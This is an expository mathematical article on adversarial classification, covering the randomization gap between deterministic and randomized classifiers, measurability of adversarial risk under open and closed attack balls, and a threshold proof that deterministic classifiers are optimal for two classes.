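# Whether deterministic classifiers can attain the optimal adversarial risk in binary and multiclass classification

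## Classifiers, attacks and the optimal adversarial risk

A classifier is a rule that assigns one of finitely many labels to an input, for example the name of an animal to a photograph. Researchers have known since about 2013 that very small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate neural network mislabel it. Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers facing an attacker who makes such changes. In the usual model, the attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance, the attack radius $\varepsilon$, and the classifier is judged by its error after the worst permitted moves.

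One common defence makes the classifier's output random. Engineers add noise to the input or the network's weights, or choose one of several networks at random for each query, hoping that unpredictability makes the classifier harder to attack. With two classes and no restriction on the classifier, a deterministic classifier, which gives each input one fixed label, can achieve the lowest possible error under attack. With three or more classes, randomized classifiers can do strictly better. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier theorems that seem to conflict on whether randomization helps. Much of that conflict arises because the theorems concern different questions.

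### Deterministic and randomized classifiers

Let $\mathcal X$ be the space of inputs, usually $\mathbb R^d$ with some norm, and let $\mathcal Y=\{1,\dots,K\}$ be the set of labels. The data distribution $\rho$ is a probability distribution over pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is its true label. A deterministic classifier is a function $f:\mathcal X\to\mathcal Y$. Its zero-one loss on $(x,y)$ is 1 if $f(x)\neq y$ and 0 otherwise.

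A randomized classifier $h$ gives each input $x$ a probability $h(x)_y$ for every label $y$. These probabilities sum to 1, and the label for $x$ is a draw from them. The zero-one loss becomes the chance that the draw comes out wrong:

$$\ell(h,(x,y)) = 1-h(x)_y .$$

A deterministic classifier is the special case that assigns probability 1 to one label at each input, and the formula then reduces to the earlier loss.

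Many papers call deterministic classifiers "hard" and randomized ones "soft" or "probabilistic". The loss above applies to a label drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities. In practice, as García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) point out in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, people often use a soft classifier by choosing its most probable label, which produces a deterministic classifier with a different loss. If $h$ gives the true label probability 0.6, a randomly drawn label is wrong 40% of the time, while the most probable label is correct.

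One can also randomize by drawing a whole deterministic classifier $f$ from a distribution $\mu$ and applying it. At a single input $x$, this is equivalent to drawing the label from a distribution, since the probability of label $y$ is the probability that $\mu$ picks an $f$ with $f(x)=y$. The two descriptions differ only when the choice of $f$ is restricted.

### Without an attacker, randomizing never helps

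The ordinary risk, or clean risk, is the expected loss $R_0(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\,(1-h(x)_y)$. Write $\eta_y(x)$ for the probability that the true label is $y$ when the input is $x$. At a given $x$ the expected loss is

$$1-\sum_{y} h(x)_y\,\eta_y(x).$$

The sum is a weighted average of $\eta_1(x),\dots,\eta_K(x)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that maximum when all the weight is on a most likely label. Since the loss at $x$ involves $h$ only at $x$, choosing such a label at every input minimizes the overall risk. The resulting function is the Bayes classifier, which is deterministic. If an input is a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40% of the time, always saying "cat" is wrong in 40% of cases, while saying "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" otherwise is wrong in 48%. A classifier minimizes the risk exactly when it gives probability zero to every label that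 is not a most likely one, so it can randomize only among tied labels.

A cruder argument also covers restricted sets of classifiers. The ordinary risk of a mixture $\mu$ is the average of the risks of the classifiers in it, and an average cannot lie below the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the values being averaged. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, conclude that the deterministic and randomized infima are equal whenever there is no attacker.

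### What the attacker knows

Now let an attacker replace $x$ by any $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$. The true label stays $y$. The adversarial risk of $h$ is

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\big(1-h(x')_y\big)\Big].$$

For a deterministic $f$, the loss at $(x,y)$ is 1 if $f$ assigns a label other than $y$ to at least one point in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$.

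The defender first commits to $h$. The attacker, who knows $h$, including its probabilities, and sees the pair $(x,y)$, then picks $x'$. The draw from $h(x')$ happens only after that. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the attacker the architecture, the gradients and unlimited queries, and withhold only the randomness behind the draw.

The formula reflects this order, with the supremum outside the expectation over the draw. If the attacker could see which $f$ was drawn before moving $x$, the supremum would move inside the expectation, and the risk of a mixture would equal the average of its members' adversarial risks, which is never below the lowest risk among them. Any advantage of randomization therefore comes from hiding the draw. It also depends on counting only one attempt per input. An attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success is harder to resist, because a classifier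 that is right with probability 0.9 on each of ten independent tries is right on all ten only about 35% of the time.

Pydi and Jog (2022) review other definitions of adversarial risk in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. Under the definition above, a prediction at $x'$ is an error if it differs from the original label, even where $x'$ looks more like a member of another class. A classifier that is perfect on clean data can therefore have positive adversarial risk. The risk can be zero only if the regions where the classes occur lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

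The optimal adversarial risk over a set of classifiers is the infimum of $R_\varepsilon$ over that set. Write $R^*_{\rm det}$ for its value over deterministic classifiers and $R^*_{\rm rand}$ for its value over randomized ones. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, call the difference the randomization gap:

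$$\text{gap}=R^*_{\rm det}-R^*_{\rm rand}\;\ge\;0 .$$

The optimal adversarial risk over deterministic classifiers cannot be lower than the optimum over randomized ones, because every deterministic classifier is also a randomized one. When the set of allowed classifiers contains all measurable ones, the optimal risk is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of any trained classifier, whatever its architecture. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) therefore use it as a benchmark in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*. A classifier that attains this bound is an adversarial Bayes classifier.

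### Why one cannot optimize input by input

With two labels, 0 and 1, a deterministic classifier is determined by the set $A$ of inputs that it labels 1. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of label 1 at $x$. The ordinary risk is the integral of $1-\eta(x)$ over $A$ plus the integral of $\eta(x)$ over its complement $A^c$. Each input lies in exactly one of these sets, so placing it in the set with the smaller integrand minimizes the risk.

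Under attack both sets grow. Let $A^\varepsilon$ be the set of all points within $\varepsilon$ of $A$, and define $(A^c)^\varepsilon$ in the same way. Then, with $\mathbb P$ for the distribution of the inputs,

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\int (1-\eta)\,\mathbf 1_{A^\varepsilon}+\eta\,\mathbf 1_{(A^c)^\varepsilon}\;d\mathbb P .$$

The enlarged sets overlap in a band along the decision boundary. Inside the band the integrand is $(1-\eta)+\eta=1$, so the attacker can cause an error whatever the true label is. The obstacle, according to Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, is that the loss at $x$ depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout a ball around $x$. Relabelling one point $z$ can change the loss at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $z$, lowering it at some and raising it at others, so $\eta(z)$ alone no longer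 determines the best label for $z$.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, bound the amount by which a binary classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary Bayes risk. They add the classifier's excess ordinary risk to the probability that an input has both predicted labels within reach of an attack, and show that the adversarial excess always lies between half this sum and the full sum. Where the most likely label changes back and forth over short distances, a classifier that follows the changes leaves more inputs within an attack's reach of its decision boundary, while one that ignores them makes more ordinary errors.

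The averaging argument also fails, because the worst-case loss of a mixture can be smaller than the average of its members' worst-case losses. An attack that fools one member may not fool another. So neither of the two easy proofs that randomization doesn't help works, though this doesn't prove that it helps.

### Two points at distance 1

Suppose the data lie on a line, with a red point of mass 0.7 at 0 and a blue point of mass 0.3 at 1, and $\varepsilon=0.6$. The attacker can move the red point anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6 and the blue point anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6, so both can land between 0.4 and 0.6.

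| Deterministic classifier | Clean risk | Mass with both labels in reach | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue from 0.5 upward, red below | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue beyond 0.6, red up to and including 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Red everywhere | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The cut halfway between the points makes no errors on clean data but is always wrong under attack. The constant classifier misclassifies only the blue point, with or without an attack. The cut at 0.6 has the same adversarial risk as the constant classifier, and its clean risk is 0. Both cuts are Bayes classifiers, and they differ only where there are no data. Their predictions there affect the adversarial risk but not the clean risk.

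No randomized classifier gets below 0.3. Take any $h$, let $r$ be the lowest probability of "red" within reach of the red point, and let $b$ be the lowest probability of "blue" within reach of the blue point. The input 0.5 is within reach of both. At 0.5 the probability of red is at least $r$ and that of blue at least $b$, so $r+b\le 1$. Hence

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=0.7(1-r)+0.3(1-b)=1-0.7r-0.3b\;\ge\;1-0.7(r+b)\;\ge\;0.3 .$$

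The optimal adversarial risk is thus 0.3, and the randomization gap is 0. A classifier that outputs "red" with probability 0.7 everywhere, in proportion to the masses, has an adversarial risk of 0.42. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification …*, apply the same constraint to any finite data set. If an adversary can move points of different classes to the same input, the probabilities of a correct label guaranteed for those points sum to at most 1.

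With equal masses of 0.5, the same calculation gives an optimal risk of 0.5, which every constant classifier, random or not, attains. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that for two equally likely classes with input distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$, the optimal risk is $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1))$, where $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of mass that a matching of the two distributions can leave in pairs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Here the two points are 1 apart and $2\varepsilon$ is 1.2, so $D_\varepsilon=0$ and the formula again gives 0.5.

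With masses 0.7 and 0.3 again, but $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, the balls do not overlap and the cut at 0.5 has adversarial risk 0. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the optimal adversarial risk depends on a convention. It is 0.3 if the attacker may move a point by the full distance $\varepsilon$ (the closed-ball model) and 0 if every move must be shorter than $\varepsilon$ (the open-ball model).

### Four questions that often run together

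The adversarial risk is always well defined on finitely many data points. In general, taking the supremum of a measurable function over closed balls can produce a function that is not measurable, so its integral is undefined. The definition of the risk then has to be modified.

The randomization gap is zero if deterministic and randomized classifiers have the same infimum of adversarial risk. Deterministic classifiers can then come arbitrarily close to the optimal risk, though possibly none attains it.

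A classifier is optimal only if its risk equals the infimum. Even without an attacker, some restricted sets of classifiers contain no optimal classifier. For example, let the inputs be uniform between −1 and 1, let the true label be 1 above zero and 0 below, and allow only classifiers that switch from 0 to 1 at some point strictly greater than zero. The infimum of the risk is 0, but every allowed classifier has positive risk. When all measurable classifiers are allowed, it is easier to prove that an optimum exists if they can be randomized, because the average of two randomized classifiers is also a randomized classifier. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, accordingly describe replacing labels with probabilities as a convexification of the problem.

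García Trillos and colleagues prove that a minimizer of the adversarial risk exists among randomized classifiers. For three or more classes, this leaves open whether any deterministic classifier does as well. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues blur this distinction when reviewing earlier work in 2023. They cite the proof that a deterministic classifier attains the optimal risk and say that García Trillos and colleagues extend it to many classes.

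Adversarial classification can be treated as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the classifier loses, and one can then ask whether the game has an equilibrium. An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, either one deterministic classifier or one attack that sends each labelled input to one place. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices.

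An equilibrium consists of an optimal classifier and an attack that maximizes the risk when the attacker has to commit first and the classifier can respond. The two orders of play must also give the same value, and Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, stress that they need not. The example with masses 0.7 and 0.3 has a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker moves both points to 0.5 and the classifier outputs "red" everywhere. Against that attack, "red" is the best answer at 0.5, with error 0.3, and all attacks do equally well against a constant classifier.

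## When the adversarial risk is a well-defined number

When the adversary can move a point anywhere in a closed ball, the worst-case loss may not be measurable even if the classifier is, and the adversarial risk is then undefined. This happens only for contrived classifiers, never for neural networks with continuous activations. The problem still matters because the optimal adversarial risk is an infimum over all classifiers, including contrived ones, and proofs that an optimum exists often construct it as a limit whose regularity isn't guaranteed in advance.

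### Borel sets and measurable functions

Volume cannot be defined consistently for every subset of $\mathbb R^d$. Probability theory therefore assigns probabilities only to the sets in a chosen collection, called a σ-algebra, that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any countable family of them. The usual choice is the Borel σ-algebra, the smallest one that contains all open sets. Its members, called Borel sets, include all closed sets, all countable sets and nearly every set one can write down explicitly. A real-valued function $g$ is Borel if the set $\{x: g(x)>t\}$ is Borel for every real number $t$.

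Take a deterministic binary classifier that answers 1 on a Borel set $A$. On inputs with true label 0, its worst loss is the indicator function of the enlarged set $A^\varepsilon$, which is Borel exactly when $A^\varepsilon$ is. Randomized classifiers raise the same question once for each level $t$, because

$$\Big\{x:\sup_{x'\text{ within reach of }x} g(x')>t\Big\}=\{x: g(x)>t\}^{\varepsilon}.$$

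The supremum of countably many Borel functions is Borel, since it exceeds $t$ exactly where at least one of them does, and a countable union of Borel sets is Borel. This argument does not cover a supremum over a ball, which contains uncountably many points, because an uncountable union of Borel sets need not be Borel.

### Open balls cause no trouble

In the open-ball model, $A^\varepsilon$ is the union of the open balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the points of $A$. Any union of open sets is open, so $A^\varepsilon$ is open, and hence Borel, for every set $A$.

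Luiro, Parviainen and Saksman (2012), in *On the existence and uniqueness of p-harmonious functions*, use this argument for a random game in which two players push a token by steps shorter than $\varepsilon$. They also show that a player can choose each step as a Borel function of the token's position and come as close as desired to the best step everywhere. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, use open balls for adversarial classification, partly to avoid the measurability problem.

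### Why closed balls do

A union of closed balls need not be closed. Pydi and Jog illustrate this on the line with $A=(0,1]$. Enlarging $A$ by open balls gives $(-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)$, and enlarging it by closed balls gives $(-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$. The set of all points whose distance from $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$ is larger, $[-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$. The point $-\varepsilon$ has distance $\varepsilon$ from $A$ because points of $A$ come arbitrarily close to 0, but every point of $A$ is more than $\varepsilon$ away from it.

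On the line the closed-ball enlargement is always Borel, since a union of intervals of equal positive length consists of an open set and at most countably many endpoints. In higher dimensions the boundary can contain uncountably many points, and this argument fails. What remains true is that the enlargement is a projection, which Awasthi and colleagues show as follows for any complete separable metric space $\mathcal X$:

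1. The set $\mathcal X\times A$ of pairs $(x,a)$ with $a\in A$ is Borel.
2. The set $\Delta_\varepsilon$ of pairs with $d(x,a)\le\varepsilon$ is closed, and therefore Borel.
3. Their intersection is Borel. It contains the pairs in which $a$ belongs to $A$ and the attacker can move $x$ to $a$.
4. A point $x$ belongs to $A^\varepsilon$ exactly when some pair in this intersection has $x$ as its first entry. So $A^\varepsilon$ is the projection of the intersection onto the first coordinate.

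The projection of a Borel set is analytic, but it need not be Borel. A classical theorem gives a Borel set in the plane whose projection to the line is not Borel. Projection preserves unions but not intersections. For example, the sets $\{(0,0)\}$ and $\{(0,1)\}$ are disjoint, yet both project to $\{0\}$ on the horizontal axis. Constructing Borel sets can require countable intersections and complements as well as unions, so we cannot show that a projection is Borel by projecting each step of the construction.

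Luiro and colleagues turn that planar set into a counterexample for closed balls, which they credit to Tapani Hyttinen. In Pydi and Jog's version for attack radius $\varepsilon$, one starts with a Borel set $S$ in the square $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ whose projection $S_1$ to the first coordinate is not Borel. One then bends the square onto a half-cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ in $\mathbb R^3$:

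$$(x_1,x_2)\;\mapsto\;\Big(x_1,\;x_2,\;\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-x_2^2}\Big).$$

Let $A$ be the image of $S$, which is also Borel. Every point of the cylinder is at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from the central axis, and its nearest point on the axis has the same first coordinate. A point $(t,0,0)$ on the axis is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ exactly when $t\in S_1$. The intersection of $A^\varepsilon$ with the axis is thus a copy of $S_1$, which is not Borel, so $A^\varepsilon$ is not Borel either. This construction does not work with open balls of radius $\varepsilon$, because those centered on the axis do not intersect $A$.

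*The obstacle problem for the p-laplacian via optimal stopping of Tug-of-War games* (2014) also shows that, with closed balls, there may be no Borel rule that selects even a nearly best move for every $x$. It relates the example to Erdős and Stone's construction of two Borel sets, one of them compact, whose sum is not Borel. The enlargement $A^\varepsilon$ is also a sum of two sets, and the example shows that such a sum can fail to be Borel even when one of the sets is a closed ball.

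The adversarial risk is well defined for a neural network that has continuous activations and predicts the label with the largest output. Each of its decision regions in $\mathbb R^d$ is a countable union of closed and bounded sets. Enlarging a closed and bounded set by a closed ball gives another such set, and enlarging a union gives the union of the enlarged sets. The enlarged region is therefore a countable union of closed sets, so it is Borel.

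### Repairing the closed-ball model

The most general repair keeps the classifiers Borel and lets the data distribution assign probabilities to more sets. For a finite Borel measure $\nu$, let $\mathcal L_\nu(\mathcal X)$ be the completion of the Borel σ-algebra, which adds all subsets of Borel sets of $\nu$-measure zero. The universal σ-algebra is the intersection of these completions over all finite Borel measures:

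$$\mathcal U(\mathcal X)=\bigcap_{\nu}\mathcal L_\nu(\mathcal X).$$

A set in $\mathcal U(\mathcal X)$ is universally measurable. For every data distribution, such a set differs from some Borel set only within a set of probability zero, so its probability is determined. Analytic sets are universally measurable, a result that García Trillos and colleagues trace to Luzin and Sierpiński. The closed-ball adversarial risk of every Borel classifier, deterministic or randomized, is therefore a well-defined number.

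Awasthi and colleagues also allow the classifier itself to be universally measurable. In their existence proof, they enlarge a set, take the complement of the result and enlarge again. The complement of an analytic set is generally not analytic, so the result for Borel sets doesn't cover the second enlargement. They therefore state that in $\mathbb R^d$ the enlargement of any universally measurable set is universally measurable. They originally claimed this for every metric space but withdrew that claim in the corrected version of their paper.

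The proof for $\mathbb R^d$ still has a gap. It applies the map $(h,a)\mapsto(h,a+h)$ to all pairs with $\|h\|\le\varepsilon$ and $a\in A$, and treats the image as the set of all pairs $(h,z)$ with $\|h\|\le\varepsilon$ and $z\in A^\varepsilon$. If $A=\{0\}$, the image contains only the pairs $(h,h)$, but the second set contains every pair $(h,z)$ with $\|h\|\le\varepsilon$ and $\|z\|\le\varepsilon$. The projection argument for Borel sets does not use this step.

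In $\mathbb R^d$, Pydi and Jog give a more elementary fix based on Lebesgue measure, the ordinary notion of volume. The closed-ball enlargement $A^\varepsilon$ consists of the open set of points at distance less than $\varepsilon$ from $A$ and possibly some points of the set $E$ at distance exactly $\varepsilon$. They show that $E$ has volume zero.

To see why, take a point $e$ in $E$ and a radius $r\le\varepsilon$. Some $a\in A$ lies less than $\varepsilon+r/4$ from $e$. Move a distance $r/2$ from $e$ towards $a$, and draw a ball of radius $r/4$ around the point reached. Every point of this ball is less than $\varepsilon$ from $a$, so none belongs to $E$. Every small ball around a point of $E$ therefore contains a ball of a quarter its radius that misses $E$. This means $E$ has zero volume, because a set of positive volume fills nearly all of any sufficiently small ball around almost every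 one of its points.

Therefore, $A^\varepsilon$ is Lebesgue measurable. If every class has a probability density, $A^\varepsilon$ also has a well-defined probability, which is the same for open and closed balls. Applying this argument at every level $t$ shows that every classifier, randomized or not, then has the same risk under both models.

If the class distributions lack densities, Lebesgue measurability is not enough to make the adversarial risk well defined. Suppose all inputs of one class lie on a line in the plane. Every subset of the line has area zero and is therefore Lebesgue measurable, but some subsets have no well-defined length, and the class distribution may not assign them a probability. Pydi and Jog state their theorem for all data distributions and all Lebesgue measurable sets. For distributions without densities, it is safer to restrict the classifiers to Borel sets and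 rely on universal measurability.

### An attacker who chooses a distribution

The measurability problem comes from the supremum inside the integral, and one can rewrite the attack so that the supremum stands outside. Let $\rho_y$ be the part of the data distribution that carries label $y$. In the distribution-perturbing model, the attacker replaces each $\rho_y$ by another measure $\tilde\rho_y$, subject to the condition that some way of transporting $\rho_y$ to $\tilde\rho_y$ moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$. In the language of optimal transport, $\tilde\rho_y$ lies within ∞-Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of $\rho_y$. The risk of a classifier $h$ is then

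$$\sup_{\tilde\rho}\;\sum_{y}\int \big(1-h(x)_y\big)\,d\tilde\rho_y(x).$$

Each integral is that of a Borel function against a Borel measure, so the definition needs no larger σ-algebra.

The new attacker can split the mass at one input and send the parts to different places. Against a fixed classifier this brings no gain, since sending everything to a worst place, or nearly worst if none is worst, does at least as well. Pydi and Jog prove that for every Borel set $A$

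$$\sup_{\tilde\rho_y}\tilde\rho_y(A)=\rho_y(A^\varepsilon),$$

with closed balls on the right. The left side cannot be larger, because mass that ends in $A$ must have started in $A^\varepsilon$. For the other direction, they use a selection theorem to find a universally measurable map that sends each point of $A^\varepsilon$ to a point of $A$ within $\varepsilon$. The map may fail to be Borel, but the distribution it produces is an ordinary Borel measure. So the closed-ball and distribution-perturbing models give every deterministic binary classifier the same risk. The risks of randomized classifiers agree as well, although no single distribution need achieve the supremum.

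García Trillos and colleagues write the same model with a transport cost, which is 0 for moves of length at most $\varepsilon$ and infinite for longer ones. They prove that it has a Borel solution that also solves the closed-ball problem, and they recommend it for computation because algorithms for optimal transport apply to it. Open balls make measurability easy, but limits are harder to handle with them than with closed balls. In the paper's notation, the open-ball model would assign infinite cost to moves of length exactly $\varepsilon$. That cost is not lower semicontinuous, since a sequence of permitted moves can converge to a forbidden one, so their existence theorem does not apply directly.

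### Which classifiers each paper optimizes over

Two theorems about "the optimal adversarial risk" may concern different attacks and different sets of classifiers. Earlier work on closed balls had obtained universally measurable solutions. Frank and Niles-Weed obtain Borel solutions for two classes in $\mathbb R^d$ in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) and *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023). García Trillos and colleagues obtain Borel solutions for any number of classes, with randomized classifiers.

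| Work | Attack | Input space | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog | Closed balls, nearby distributions | Complete separable metric spaces, with stronger results in $\mathbb R^d$ | Binary, deterministic: Borel, or Lebesgue measurable in $\mathbb R^d$ |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Closed balls | $\mathbb R^d$ | Binary, deterministic: universally measurable |
| Bungert and colleagues | Open balls | Separable metric spaces | Binary, deterministic: Borel |
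| García Trillos and colleagues | Open balls, closed balls, nearby distributions | Complete separable metric spaces whose closed bounded sets are compact | Any number of classes, randomized: Borel |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use closed balls but build their randomized classifiers from a given set of deterministic ones. They assume the loss is a Borel function of the input and the chosen classifier together. Averaging the loss over the classifiers then gives a Borel function of the input, so the loss under attack is universally measurable.

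A universally measurable classifier can always be made Borel by changing it on a set of probability zero. This leaves the ordinary risk unchanged but may change the adversarial risk. For example, suppose the data have a density and a classifier outputs 1 at points with rational coordinates and 0 elsewhere. It has the same ordinary risk as the classifier that always outputs 0, but under attack it is wrong on every input, because every ball contains points of both kinds.

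The choice of σ-algebra has less effect on the optimal value. Pydi and Jog show that for two classes in $\mathbb R^d$, classifiers that output 1 on a closed set give the same infimum as all Borel classifiers. Irregular decision regions therefore do not lower the infimum in this setting, although there may be no closed set that attains it.

### When open and closed balls give the same optimum

Write $R^*_{\rm open}(\varepsilon)$ and $R^*_{\rm closed}(\varepsilon)$ for the optimal adversarial risks over randomized Borel classifiers in the two models. García Trillos and colleagues prove that these are equal for all but at most countably many values of $\varepsilon$. An open ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lies inside the closed ball of the same radius, which lies inside any larger open ball. For every $\delta>0$, therefore,

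$$R^*_{\rm open}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;R^*_{\rm closed}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;R^*_{\rm open}(\varepsilon+\delta).$$

If $R^*_{\rm open}$ is continuous at $\varepsilon$, the two outer terms become equal in the limit as $\delta$ shrinks to zero. Because $R^*_{\rm open}$ never decreases as $\varepsilon$ grows and stays between 0 and 1, it has at most $n$ jumps of size $1/n$ or more for each $n$, and therefore at most countably many jumps in all. The same argument applies to deterministic classifiers alone, so the randomization gap is also the same in both models for all but countably many $\varepsilon$.

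When the two optimal risks are equal, every optimal classifier for closed balls is also optimal for open balls, but the converse can fail. Put a red point at 0 and a blue point at 1, each with mass $\tfrac12$, and let $\varepsilon=0.3$. Both optimal risks are 0. A classifier that answers "red" below 0.3 and "blue" from 0.3 upward has open-ball risk 0, but in the closed-ball model the attacker can move the red point to 0.3, where it is misclassified, so the risk is $\tfrac12$.

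The optimal risks with open and closed balls can differ at exceptional values of $\varepsilon$, as they do for the points of mass 0.7 and 0.3 when $\varepsilon=0.5$. García Trillos and colleagues give a version with two points of different classes, each with mass $\tfrac12$, at distance exactly $2\varepsilon$. The optimal risk is then 0 with open balls and $\tfrac12$ with closed balls, because the adversary can move both points to the midpoint only if the balls are closed. For these data, the two models have the same optimal risk at every other positive attack radius.

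A finite data set in $\mathbb R^d$ has only finitely many exceptional radii, and each is a radius at which some group of balls first shares a common point. Other distributions can have infinitely many. For example, suppose $q_1,q_2,\dots$ are the rational numbers between 0 and 1, and the data consist of pairs of points on a line, with the pairs far apart from one another. The two points of pair $k$ have opposite classes, lie at distance $q_k$, and have mass $2^{-k-1}$ each. At $\varepsilon=q_k/2$ the closed-ball optimum exceeds the open-ball optimum by $2^{-k-1}$, so every interval of radii between 0 and $\tfrac12$ contains exceptional radii. If every class has a density on $\mathbb R^d$, there are no exceptional radii.

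## Replacing a randomized binary classifier by a deterministic one

For any randomized binary classifier, there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is no higher. It answers 1 exactly where the randomized classifier's probability of 1 exceeds a suitable threshold $\alpha$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved this in their 2023 paper. The randomization gap for two classes is therefore zero over all Borel classifiers. The argument fails with three or more classes, where randomization can lower the optimal risk, as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues confirm in their 2025 paper.

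Let the labels be 0 and 1, and write $h(x)$ for the probability that the randomized classifier answers 1 at $x$. Its loss at $x$ is $h(x)$ if the true label is 0 and $1-h(x)$ if the true label is 1. For each level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the threshold classifier $h^\alpha$ answers 1 where $h(x)>\alpha$ and 0 elsewhere. The theorem is that every Borel function $h:\mathcal X\to[0,1]$ satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(h)\;\ge\;\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\inf_{\alpha}R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha).$$

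The second inequality holds because an average cannot be lower than the infimum of the values averaged. The first is the main claim of the theorem. It implies that at least one threshold classifier has risk no higher than $R_\varepsilon(h)$, because if they all had higher risk, their average would also exceed $R_\varepsilon(h)$.

### Drawing the level at random

Any number $t$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

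$$t=\int_0^1 \mathbf 1\{t>\alpha\}\,d\alpha ,$$

because the integrand is 1 for levels below $t$ and 0 from $t$ upward. This is the layer-cake identity. With $t=h(x)$ it becomes $h(x)=\int_0^1 h^\alpha(x)\,d\alpha$. So if one draws $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and applies $h^\alpha$, the chance of answering 1 at $x$ is exactly $h(x)$. Every randomized binary classifier is in this sense a mixture of its own threshold classifiers.

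Hiding the drawn $\alpha$ from the attacker does not reduce this mixture's adversarial risk, because the decision regions of the threshold classifiers are nested, with the region labelled 1 only able to shrink as $\alpha$ increases. If the attacker moves an input of class 0 to the point within reach where $h$ is highest, that move fools every threshold classifier that any permitted move could fool. For an input of class 1, moving to the point within reach where $h$ is lowest does the same.

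### The proof

The proof makes this precise without assuming that $h$ has a highest or lowest value within reach. It uses a lemma about exchanging a supremum and a threshold. Let $\succ$ stand for either $>$ or $\ge$, and let $x'$ range over the closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. Then

$$\mathbf 1\Big\{\sup_{x'}h(x')\succ\alpha\Big\}\;\ge\;\sup_{x'}\mathbf 1\{h(x')\succ\alpha\}.$$

If the right side is 1, some $x'$ within reach satisfies $h(x')\succ\alpha$. The supremum is at least $h(x')$, so the left side is 1 too.

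With a strict inequality the two sides are always equal, since a supremum exceeds $\alpha$ only if one of the values does. With $\ge$ they can differ, but only when $\alpha$ equals the supremum and $h$ does not attain it at any point the attacker can reach. For example, let $h(x')=x'$ for $0\le x'<1$ and $h(x')=0$ elsewhere, and let the attacker reach the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The supremum of $h$ is 1 but $h$ never attains it, so at $\alpha=1$ the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The two sides agree at every level if $h$ is continuous on $\mathbb R^d$ or takes finitely many values, because $h$ then attains its supremum over every closed ball.

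$M(x)$ denotes the supremum of $h$ over the ball around $x$, and $m(x)$ denotes the infimum. Under attack, the loss of $h$ at $x$ is $M(x)$ if the true label is 0 and $1-m(x)$ if it is 1. The proof compares these losses with those of the threshold classifiers.

1. If the true label is 0, the attacker fools $h^\alpha$ when some $x'$ within reach has $h(x')>\alpha$. By the lemma with the strict sign, this happens exactly when $\alpha<M(x)$. These levels form an interval of length $M(x)$.
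2. If the true label is 1, the attacker fools $h^\alpha$ when some $x'$ within reach has $h(x')\le\alpha$, or equivalently $1-h(x')\ge 1-\alpha$. The lemma with $\ge$, applied to $1-h$, gives $1-m(x)\ge 1-\alpha$, so $\alpha\ge m(x)$. The length of this set of levels is at most $1-m(x)$.
3. For every labelled input, the loss of $h^\alpha$ under attack, averaged over $\alpha$, is therefore at most the loss of $h$ under attack.
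4. Taking the expectation over the data gives the theorem. The order of the two integrals, over data and over levels, does not matter because the losses are never negative (Tonelli's theorem).

The first inequality of the theorem is in fact an equality. In step 2, the only level at or above $m(x)$ at which the attack can fail is $m(x)$ itself, and a single level has length zero. So the average loss of the threshold classifiers equals the loss of $h$ at every labelled input, whether or not $h$ attains its infimum:

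$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state this equality only for functions $h$ that are continuous or take finitely many values. This covers randomized ensembles and classifiers that perturb their input with noise drawn from a probability density.

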